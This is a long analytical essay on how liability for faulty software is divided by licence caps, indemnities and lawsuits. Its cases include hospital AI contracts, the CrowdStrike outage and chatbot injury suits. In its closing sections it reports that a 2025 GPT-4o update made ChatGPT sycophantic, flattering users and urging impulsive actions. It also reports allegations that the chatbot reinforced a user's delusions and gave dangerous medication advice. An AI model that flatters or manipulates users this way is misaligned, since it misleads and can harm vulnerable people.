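A hospital that pays for a missed diagnosis may try to recover the money from the company whose software contributed to it. How much it gets back often depends on its licence agreement. Suppose a US hospital pays the maker $150,000 a year for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A latent defect makes the software miss one kind of tumour. The software and the radiologist both miss a patient's cancer of this kind, and the delay causes $2m of harm. The hospital's malpractice insurer pays her in full. If a court would hold the maker and the hospital equally responsible, and no contract term interferes, the insurer recovers $1m from the maker, and the maker's share *s* is 0.5.

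### How a licence lowers the maker's share

Lunit's *Vendor Master License and Services Agreement* (2026), a US contract for breast-imaging AI, licenses the software to the hospital "as is", apart from a warranty that it will perform materially as its documentation describes. If it does not, Lunit tries to correct the problem, and if that fails, the hospital can cancel and get back its fees for the unused period. A single missed cancer may not breach the warranty, because no such tool finds every cancer. The "as is" term weakens the hospital's contract claim, but the hospital can still argue that Lunit shares the blame for the patient's injury.

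The hospital also agrees to use the software only as "an adjunct" to diagnosis, and not to let it "replace or overrule" a clinician's judgment. The vendor can then argue that the radiologist was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If a jury agrees and puts 80% of the blame on the hospital, *s* falls to 0.2.

Each side promises to indemnify the other for injuries it causes, but Lunit's promise excludes claims related to the hospital's combining the software with "any other content or materials". That exclusion could matter a great deal for a tool that works with the hospital's own image archive. The hospital's promise also covers its breaches of contract, so if its radiologist simply accepted the software's result and the patient sued Lunit, the hospital might have to reimburse Lunit.

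The cap has the largest effect. Lunit's total liability to the hospital cannot exceed the fees for the previous 12 months, "notwithstanding any terms to the contrary", so the cap appears to limit the indemnity too. In the example, the insurer recovers $150,000 instead of $1m, and *s* is 0.075. No such cap limits what the hospital owes Lunit. Lunit's limit rises to $3m for breaches of confidentiality or data security, which is 20 times its limit for misreading the mammogram in the example.

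A broad hold-harmless clause can reduce *s* to zero. Cercare Medical (2021) requires customers of its perfusion-imaging software, which maps blood flow, to "defend, indemnify and hold harmless" the company against third-party claims arising from their use of it. Read literally, this clause would make a hospital reimburse the vendor even for a fault in the vendor's own code. Many US courts require clearer wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence.

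| Terms in the mammogram example | Vendor pays | Maker's share *s* |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms, blame split equally | $1m | 0.5 |
| Duty to review leads the jury to blame the hospital for 80% | $400,000 | 0.2 |
| Equal blame, cap of 12 months' fees | $150,000 | 0.075 |
| Equal blame, separate $3m cap for patient harm | $1m | 0.5 |
| Hospital holds the vendor harmless for all claims | $0 | 0 |

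Some contracts also require the vendor to carry insurance. DeepHealth's *End User License Agreement* (2026), another licence for imaging AI, requires the vendor to have $5m of general liability cover and $2m of errors and omissions cover, which pays for failures in professional services or technology. But the hospital can seldom recover that much, because this licence also caps DeepHealth's liability at 12 months' fees. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud or breach of confidentiality, but a company that did not know of a defect may have committed none of these. The $2m is also an aggregate limit for all claims together. If one fault injured patients at 20 hospitals and only that policy applied, it would provide an average of $100,000 per hospital.

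The cap does not bind the patient, but she would have to prove that the vendor was liable to her to recover from it directly.

### What happened in 51 court decisions

Patients have seldom managed this. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical claims were of three kinds. Some patients blamed software that hospitals use to manage care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface had led doctors to believe, wrongly, that they had scheduled medication. Others blamed software that doctors consult when making decisions, such as the mammogram tool. The rest blamed software in devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps.

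Patients often lost their cases because they could not identify a specific design defect. They had to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one, and most states, like Texas, also require proof of a safer alternative design. This is hard for anyone who cannot examine the model. A hospital may have the same difficulty proving that the vendor "caused" an injury within the meaning of an indemnity.

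A licence can affect the claim of a patient who never signed it. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial because they allegedly failed to question the result. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave doctors the final decision and partly because the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers. If more courts follow *Sampson*, wording like Lunit's "adjunct" clause will protect vendors from claims by patients as well as by hospitals.

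### What hospitals can bargain for

Mello and Guha argue that hospitals can get better terms because many developers are competing for their business and patient data. They suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output, and hospitals for misuse or poor deployment. They also advise hospitals to require minimum insurance and information about how the developer validated the model. A small rural hospital will probably find it harder to get these terms than a large system with millions of patient records.

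ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes higher liability caps for patient harm as increasingly common in high-risk clinical uses. It also recommends naming the hospital as an additional insured on the vendor's policies, which could let the hospital claim on that insurance regardless of the cap.

Even a contract drafted with hospitals in mind can leave patient harm under the general cap on damages. In April 2026, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations and suppliers, published model clauses in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*. The guide warns against inappropriately capping damages for "AI-related patient harm", but its sample clause lifts the cap only for breaches of confidentiality or data security, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and privacy violations.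 A hospital that copied it would get an indemnity for the software's outputs, but the cap might limit the payment.

### Why an opaque model may cost its maker less

According to Mello, an opaque model that performs poorly is likely to attract fewer lawsuits than a better model that is easy to understand, because lawyers find it hard to prove that the opaque one caused the harm (Stanford HAI, *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?*, 2024). This is a prediction and was not drawn from the 51 decisions.

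Suppose an easily understood model causes ten injuries of $1m each, and claimants prove the maker's liability for four of them. The maker pays $4m, and *s* is 0.4. A competing opaque model causes 20 such injuries, but claimants prove liability for only two. Its maker pays $2m, half as much for twice the harm, and *s* is 0.1.

A company deciding whether to make its model easier to explain would therefore have to count the extra liability as a cost. Because the same work might help it find latent defects, the incentive to leave the model opaque also discourages the company from looking for them. Hospitals can counter this incentive by refusing to buy tools they cannot check, but they have to recognise the problem before they sign the licence.

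### The company that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, took a different approach with LumineticsCore, which examines retinal images for diabetic eye disease. Primary care clinics use it to make the diagnosis without human review. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains that the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist only if the result is abnormal. A family doctor who cannot interpret retinal images would have little reason to buy such a system if every wrong diagnosis could lead to a malpractice suit.

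The company bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises a rule that the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues proposed. Under this rule, the creator of an autonomous system would be liable for the harm it causes if the clinic used it properly and for its authorised purpose. The clinic would remain responsible for using it properly. Clinicians would remain liable when a tool only assists them and they can evaluate its output themselves, so the rule would not help the radiologist in the mammogram example.

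*Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use* reports that the American Medical Association recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. Digital Diagnostics welcomed the recommendation in *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*.

This is not an unlimited guarantee, since the insurance generally pays only what the company legally owes. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, notes that developers may try to cap their total liability to a hospital and have the hospital indemnify them for harm that it or its staff cause. Digital Diagnostics' contracts with clinics do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the company does either. LumineticsCore reached the market through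 the FDA's De Novo route, so federal pre-emption might block some patients' claims. No reported court decision appears to have tested the company's commitment.

Few companies seem to have followed. The closest example is Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions in Utah under a state programme that began in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering the AI. A doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the programme samples 10% at random. But insurance does not settle who is responsible. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said it was unclear whether Doctronic would be held responsible for mistakes as a prescribing doctor is, because courts have not yet been asked to decide.

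### Who can see the fault

Even a generous indemnity or a promise to accept liability isn't much use if nobody notices the defect. Suppose mammogram software normally finds 90% of cancers, and a fault in a new version lowers that to 85%. A hospital with 40 cancer cases a year should then expect six misses instead of four. But software working normally would miss six or more in about one year out of five, so the hospital could not tell that anything was wrong. Across 100 such hospitals, expected misses would rise from 400 to 600, far more than chance could explain.

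Only the vendor is in a position to see that pattern, but it needs the hospitals' help. If a missed cancer is found a year later, the diagnosis goes into the hospital's records, not the vendor's. Lunit's contract therefore requires hospitals to report suspected incidents immediately and help investigate them. The contract does not commit Lunit to warning other hospitals, although medical device rules may require a warning in some cases.

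DeepHealth's licence allows the company to audit a hospital's use of its software but gives the hospital no right to audit DeepHealth. The hospital must also let DeepHealth review research results before publishing them. This review could delay independent studies that might reveal a fault, although the clause does not give the company an explicit veto.

The model clauses from the Health Sector Coordinating Council entitle hospitals to much more information. The vendor must report critical failures within two hours and others within 24, and provide system logs. It must warn the hospital within 48 hours if the AI's performance falls by more than an agreed amount. It must describe each update 30 days in advance and help the hospital return to the previous version if the update causes problems. The hospital may audit the vendor, and the contract may not limit either side's duty to report safety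 events to regulators.

Hospitals also need their own records. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation for NSO, which sells malpractice cover to nurses, Mello advises hospitals to document the software's inputs, outputs and version, and clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. If a hospital later discovers that the software missed a cancer, it can use these records to find every other scan that the same version read and check those scans again. The records will not always help the hospital in court, because they may also show that a radiologist dismissed a correct alert.

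These duties can protect patients even when *s* is close to zero. A maker with a low cap may have little financial reason to repair a fault, but a hospital that learns of it can switch the software off or ask a second radiologist to read the scans.

### How malpractice insurers treat AI

According to AJMC (2026), US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and hospitals can also be liable. Malpractice insurers such as The Doctors Company have so far mostly covered AI under their ordinary policies, though some cover only FDA-approved uses. But some general business insurers have begun to exclude AI. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, advises physicians to check how their insurers cover AI.

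Hospitals should check their licences against their liability insurance. Policies often exclude obligations that the policyholder accepted by contract, so a hospital that signed a broad hold-harmless clause might have to reimburse the vendor from its own funds.

In a Medscape survey of 224 physicians, reported by MDedge, 40% agreed that they wanted to do more with AI but feared the malpractice risk of moving too fast.

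A malpractice insurer could also help find defects, as a motor insurer can, if it recorded the software and version involved in each claim. Where a licence caps what the insurer could recover from the vendor, the insurer might do better to warn its policyholders than to sue.

### Patients who never chose the tool

Hospitals and doctors may not be the source of most reported harm from AI in healthcare. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems*, examined 31 database entries on AI in US healthcare from 2021 to 2024, some of which covered the same events. Twelve were about legal cases and 19 about reported harms. None of the entries involved a malpractice claim. In 11 of the 12 legal entries, an organisation such as a health insurer or state agency had used AI to make decisions that affected patients' treatment. In several prominent cases, an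 insurer refused to pay for elderly patients' care because software predicted they would recover sooner than their doctors expected. Several states used algorithms to cut or reallocate health benefits.

The sample is small, and Mansi and Riedl do not claim it is comprehensive. They also suggest why malpractice claims might be missing. Only 23% of the primary care physicians in one survey used AI to support clinical decisions, and patients may not know when a doctor has used it. Hospitals and technology companies may withdraw poor tools quickly when doctors complain.

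A hospital's software licence does not protect a patient when her insurer's software wrongly denies her claim. She did not choose that software, and her doctor could not overrule it. The insurer also has less reason than a hospital to report the fault to the maker, because a missed cancer can lead to a malpractice suit against the hospital, whereas a wrongful denial saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals or sues. Judges often stopped systems run by states fairly quickly, but private companies tended to keep theirs running until patients brought class actions.

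## A faulty update and a capped liability: Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's security product, crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The fault was in a configuration file, not a learned model, although Falcon also contains machine learning. The dispute still matters for AI because companies sell most AI software under the same kind of contract, which caps liability and excludes indirect losses. Delta Air Lines, which says it lost $500m, is trying in court to avoid the limits in its contract. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10m, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If he is right, the maker's share *s* of Delta's claimed loss is below 0.02.

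### Twenty values where the file expected 21

Falcon runs on each of a customer's computers and checks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files of new patterns to detect. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, "not code", and separate from Falcon's AI. The file that failed, Channel File 291, held patterns for detecting attackers who abuse the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data.

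In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that used a type of pattern defined with 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern CrowdStrike sent out had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matched any value, so the software did not need to inspect that input. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value there. The software looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Falcon works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart until someone repaired them by hand.

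CrowdStrike had tested this part of the software, but the tests missed the defect. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place, and a stress test used a pattern that matched any value, so they all passed. The program that checks each file before release was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike tested the first pattern of each type inside the software itself, but not every later one.

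CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of starting with a small group. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already received it.

Nobody at CrowdStrike appears to have known of the mismatch, so it was a latent defect, unlike the missing geofence in Tesla's Autopilot. It would also have been easy to find. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have caught it by testing the update on a single computer.

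### Airlines, insurers and passengers

Parametrix, an insurer that monitors cloud services, estimated soon afterwards that the outage had cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4bn. It expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5bn to $1.1bn, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Stempel reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers and cost the airline $550m in lost revenue and added expenses, though it saved $50m on fuel.

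The payments are easier to trace at United Airlines, which cancelled more than 1,600 flights. United puts its covered loss at $113.7m, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). It had to bear the first $50m itself and had several layers of cyber insurance above that. It says seven insurers paid their full limits. An eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5m, and the two companies sued each other in July 2026.

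Much of their dispute is about $20.4m that United spent on hotels, meals, cash and travel credits for stranded passengers. United says the law required these payments. Homesite says United has not identified any such law (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite's layer pays only after other insurers have paid $45m. United's loss above its own $50m is $63.7m with the passenger payments included, which uses up Homesite's layer. Without them the loss is $43.2m, and Homesite owes nothing. Homesite also alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties and wrongly counted that money towards its $50m.

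Such disputes can last years. Southwest Airlines is still in court with an insurer over a 2016 computer failure (Crowell & Moring, *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*, 2026). CrowdStrike is not a party to United's case, but an insurer that has paid United could try to recover the money from CrowdStrike, subject to any cap in United's contract.

A group of passengers sued CrowdStrike in Texas for negligence and public nuisance, and a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), a one-word opinion issued on 20 May. Delta's passengers are also suing Delta, which they say unlawfully refused them full refunds. A judge let their proposed class action go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 he allowed them to revive some of the claims he had dismissed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light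 For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). If they win, Delta's loss will grow, and the cap on CrowdStrike's liability may stop Delta from recovering the increase from CrowdStrike.

### The economic loss rule

Delta's loss was purely financial, and under the economic loss rule, a buyer with that kind of loss must generally rely on its contract and cannot sue in tort. The rule does not apply to personal injury or damage to other property, so if the crash had disabled a hospital monitor and a patient had died, the patient's family could have sued CrowdStrike for negligence. Courts also make exceptions for misrepresentation and for duties that the law imposes independently of the contract.

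Delta's contract, signed in June 2022, limits what either side can recover and excludes "any indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages", as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. The exclusion could reduce Delta's recovery even if the cap did not apply. Delta attributed about $380m of its loss to lost revenue, and a court might well treat lost ticket sales as consequential damages. Delta could then recover at most the $170m of added expenses.

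There is a reasonable case for enforcing such terms between large companies. CrowdStrike cannot easily tell which customers would lose $500m in an outage and which would lose an afternoon's work, whereas Delta knows how much it depends on its computers and can buy insurance or keep backups. A vendor whose software runs on millions of machines also risks claims from all its customers on the same day. The $5.4bn in losses that Parametrix estimated is about as much as the cash CrowdStrike held in October 2026. Without a cap, CrowdStrike would have to charge every customer for that risk.

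Delta could not inspect the update, and it says it had opted out of automatic updates. Backups and insurance can reduce the damage from a faulty update, but only CrowdStrike could have stopped this one from going out.

### Three ways round the cap

Delta mainly argues that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse gross negligence, which state law defines as the absence of even slight care. CrowdStrike can cite its 12 test cases, stress test and file checker as evidence of more than slight care, but Delta can answer that none of them involved running the actual file on a computer.

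A court can find gross negligence without finding that CrowdStrike knew of the mismatch, so a gross negligence claim can cover a latent defect more easily than a claim for punitive damages can in a case like the one against Tesla. But the standard is still low, and a maker that tests a little and misses a great deal may keep its liability cap. The exception therefore gives companies a reason to do some testing but not to do it well.

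Delta's second claim is computer trespass. A Georgia statute lets victims of unauthorised computer access sue for their losses, including lost profits. Delta says that CrowdStrike installed the update against its wishes. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replies that the contract authorised it to enter and update Delta's systems. If Delta wins this claim, CrowdStrike will have broken a duty that comes from the statute rather than the contract, which helps Delta avoid the economic loss rule.

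The third claim is fraud. Delta says CrowdStrike promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers and then used one to deliver its updates.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let a large part of the case go ahead.

| Delta's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Goes ahead |
| Computer trespass | Goes ahead |
| Fraud, over the "back door" promise | Goes ahead in a narrower form |
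| Fraud, over statements before the contract of 30 June 2022 | Dismissed |
| Strict product liability | Delta withdrew it before the ruling |
| Breach of Georgia's Fair Business Practices Act | Delta withdrew it before the ruling |

Ellerbe noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". The remark may have helped CrowdStrike with angry customers, but it also helped Delta's case, and the detailed root-cause report may do the same at trial. Other makers could conclude that explaining less is safer when their products fail.

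The ruling was a partial defeat for CrowdStrike. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Ellerbe was also unpersuaded by Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allows. Michael Carlinsky, CrowdStrike's lawyer, said he was confident that the remaining claims would fail or be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars". When Delta sued, cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko said such caps usually leave a customer with "a nominal victory in court" that costs more than it brings in, as ASIS International's *Delta Air Lines Launches Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike Over July Outage* reports.

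### How much of the loss was Delta's own doing

Even without a cap, CrowdStrike might not have to pay the full $500m. It argues that other large airlines were close to normal by the next day, and that Delta took much longer to recover because its technology was out of date and it turned down offers of help. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said his airline depended more heavily on Windows than others did, and that CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice. The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta's slow recovery and closed the inquiry in June 2026.

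United's figures allow a rough estimate of Delta's possible damages. Both airlines lost about $71,000 per cancelled flight, although United's figure includes only losses it says its insurance covers. If a jury blamed CrowdStrike only for as many Delta cancellations as United had, damages would be about $114m and *s* would be 0.23. If it blamed CrowdStrike for all of Delta's cancellations, *s* would be 1. Georgia also bars a plaintiff who is at least 50% at fault from recovering in tort, which could leave Delta with nothing on those claims.

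The case has moved slowly. On 25 October 2024, the day Delta sued, CrowdStrike filed its own suit asking a federal court to declare that it owed only what the contract provided. In its accounts for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said Delta's suit was still in discovery, the stage at which each side obtains the other's documents. There appears to have been no verdict, settlement or ruling on the cap by early December.

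### What CrowdStrike has paid so far

CrowdStrike has offered settlements to certain other customers. In the *Commitments and Contingencies* note of its 2026 annual report, the company calls the amounts immaterial and expects insurance to cover all of them. *s* on those settlements is therefore zero, apart from any increase in CrowdStrike's premiums.

Between July 2024 and April 2026, CrowdStrike recorded $195.9m of outage-related expenses after insurance, a category that includes legal and professional fees. That is many times what it says it could owe Delta, but less than two weeks of its revenue at the rate it reported in November 2026.

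Investors reacted much more strongly at first. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in two weeks, or nearly $30bn, more than five times Parametrix's estimate of the harm to large customers. The shares later recovered, and 24/7 Wall St. put the company's value at about $235bn in November 2026, nearly three times what it was before the outage. Shareholders who sued over the company's statements lost in January 2026, and courts dismissed the remaining suits against its directors in March and April. The US Justice Department, which had asked about the outage and the company's accounting, ended its examination on 25 September, according to Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) is Clearing Hurdles. Can its Financial Momentum Do the Rest?*.

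Few customers left. CrowdStrike reported that it kept 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers in the quarter to October 2024, slightly less than before. It had offered them "customer commitment packages", which included extra products and flexible terms. These were a real concession but also a sales tool. StatementDog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc (CRWD) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a results call transcript, records the company's view that the packages had helped spread its flexible subscription, Falcon Flex.

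CrowdStrike's revenue has since grown quickly, rising 28% to $1.58bn in the quarter to October 2026, and the company has agreed to buy a rival, Zscaler, for $43.9bn in shares (secwatch.observer, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal*, 2026). Vellante (2026), in *CrowdStrike's post-Mythos surge*, attributes much of the growth to companies' fear of attackers who use powerful AI models. He also warns that customers who rely on one supplier for more of their security have more to lose if it fails. Such customers will also find it harder to leave, which weakens one of the few pressures on CrowdStrike outside the courts.

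### Why CrowdStrike changed its testing

Six days after the outage, CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault by adding a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. Two days later it began using a tool that catches such mismatches when its engineers build the software. It then started testing every new pattern and releasing files in stages, with time to watch for trouble before each wider release. It also let customers choose when and where to install the files, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

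The first two fixes came before Bastian publicly threatened to sue at the end of July, and all of these changes came before Delta filed its suit. Any company would also have to make such changes to keep its customers after a failure like this. Market pressure therefore explains them better than liability does, although CrowdStrike's lawyers must have expected claims from the first day.

The cap is harder to blame for the lack of testing beforehand. Suppose CrowdStrike had expected one update in 10,000 to cause a failure on this scale, and had expected to pay 2% of $5.4bn, or $108m, for each failure. A test certain to catch the failure would have been worth $10,800 per update to CrowdStrike, ignoring the small cost of correcting a file. Trying a file on a few computers should cost much less than that. CrowdStrike probably skipped the test because it trusted its other checks, rather than because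 it had calculated that it would pay little for a crash.

The cap matters more for a small fault. If one update in 10,000 causes a single customer to lose $500,000, a test that catches the fault saves society $50 per update on average, but saves a maker that pays 2% of the loss only $1. Concern for reputation would add little to the maker's incentive to test, because one customer's loss seldom becomes news.

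Customers would not see some faults, such as an update to Falcon's machine learning that made it miss one kind of malicious program. Staged release would probably not reveal such a fault either, since CrowdStrike designed it to catch crashes, slow computers and floods of false alarms, and a missed attack produces none of these. A customer that suffered a break-in would most likely blame the attacker. If it suspected Falcon, it would have to prove that the software should have caught that attack, and its contract would probably still cap what it could recover.

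## Injury suits by chatbot users against Character Technologies and OpenAI

Unlike Delta, which negotiated its contract with CrowdStrike and could insure against an outage, someone who uses a chatbot at home accepts standard terms and has no hospital, employer or motor insurer to pay if the chatbot does harm. Users or their families bear the loss until they recover something from the maker. The chain is as short as Waymo's, but the maker's share *s* is much harder to predict because the user's own decisions usually come between the software and the injury. No jury appears to have decided such a case by early December 2026.

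### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms that led her son to believe the characters were real.

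The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was a service rather than a product and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. Her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) treats the app as a product so far as the claims concern its design, but not so far as they concern the "ideas or expressions" in it.

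Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. But the company had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's output is speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it is. The company could still raise the free-speech defence later.

Google was an important defendant because it could certainly pay damages. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024 Google struck a $2.7bn deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders, leaving behind what Garcia called "a shell of a company". Google said it had no role in the death. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped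 build it into the app. She also allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires proof that Google actually knew the product was defective.

The case ended before anyone had to prove these allegations. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. They do not appear to have reopened it. The terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot work out *s* or how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost.

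### The private suits against OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces many more claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate twelve of them, including several brought by families of people who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs' petition, filed with San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes the alleged defects as design features: ChatGPT remembered intimate details about its users, imitated human empathy, prolonged conversations, was available at any hour, and flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The plaintiffs say these features made people psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing or warnings.

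One of the twelve suits concerns Suzanne Adams, who may never have used ChatGPT. Her son killed her and then himself, and her estate says ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. She was a bystander, like the pedestrian in the courier crash. A separate federal suit involving the son's estate is also going ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

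Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave bad medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the suit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, it said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help, that his difficulties had begun before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

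### The suits by states

At least eleven states sued OpenAI over harm to users between June and November 2026. Florida sued first, alleging product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. It seeks civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints shared lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. They also allege that some of its safeguards are easy to bypass and that whistleblowers' accounts show it should have known of the dangers. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections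 for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

Texas followed on 23 October with a consumer protection suit. On 17 November Oregon announced a $2.035bn action (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state seeks stronger safeguards and at least $2bn in compensation for its residents, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). California also sued that month, but over cybersecurity incidents.

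| Suit | Court | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal, Florida | Settled and dismissed, January 2026 |
| Twelve coordinated suits against OpenAI | State, San Francisco | Coordinated; no verdict or ruling on the product question found |
| Four private suits filed in October 2026 | State, San Francisco | Plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the coordinated suits |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal, Florida | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
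| Florida | State | Filed 1 June 2026 |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | State courts in each | Filed 14 October 2026 |
| Texas | State | Filed 23 October 2026 |
| Oregon | Not stated in the announcement | Announced 17 November 2026 |

The states' main theory could apply to defects that OpenAI never found. If a company says its product is safe without testing for a danger, the statement may be deceptive even if the company didn't know of the danger.

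### A fault OpenAI found three days after release

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had seen the problem by 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

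OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described what had gone wrong. Before releasing the update, the company had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

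Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the release process included no test for it. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

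The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like flattery. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

A small trial would also miss rare harm. Suppose the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 people would have a 90% chance of including no such user. If the update then reached all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, it would harm 5,000 of them.

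On 2 May 2025, almost four months before the Raine family sued, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let a model's poor behaviour block its release even when its metrics were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. Complaints from OpenAI's own users are a more likely explanation for its speed than Garcia's case against a competitor, which was already under way.

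### Not looked for, underrated or accepted

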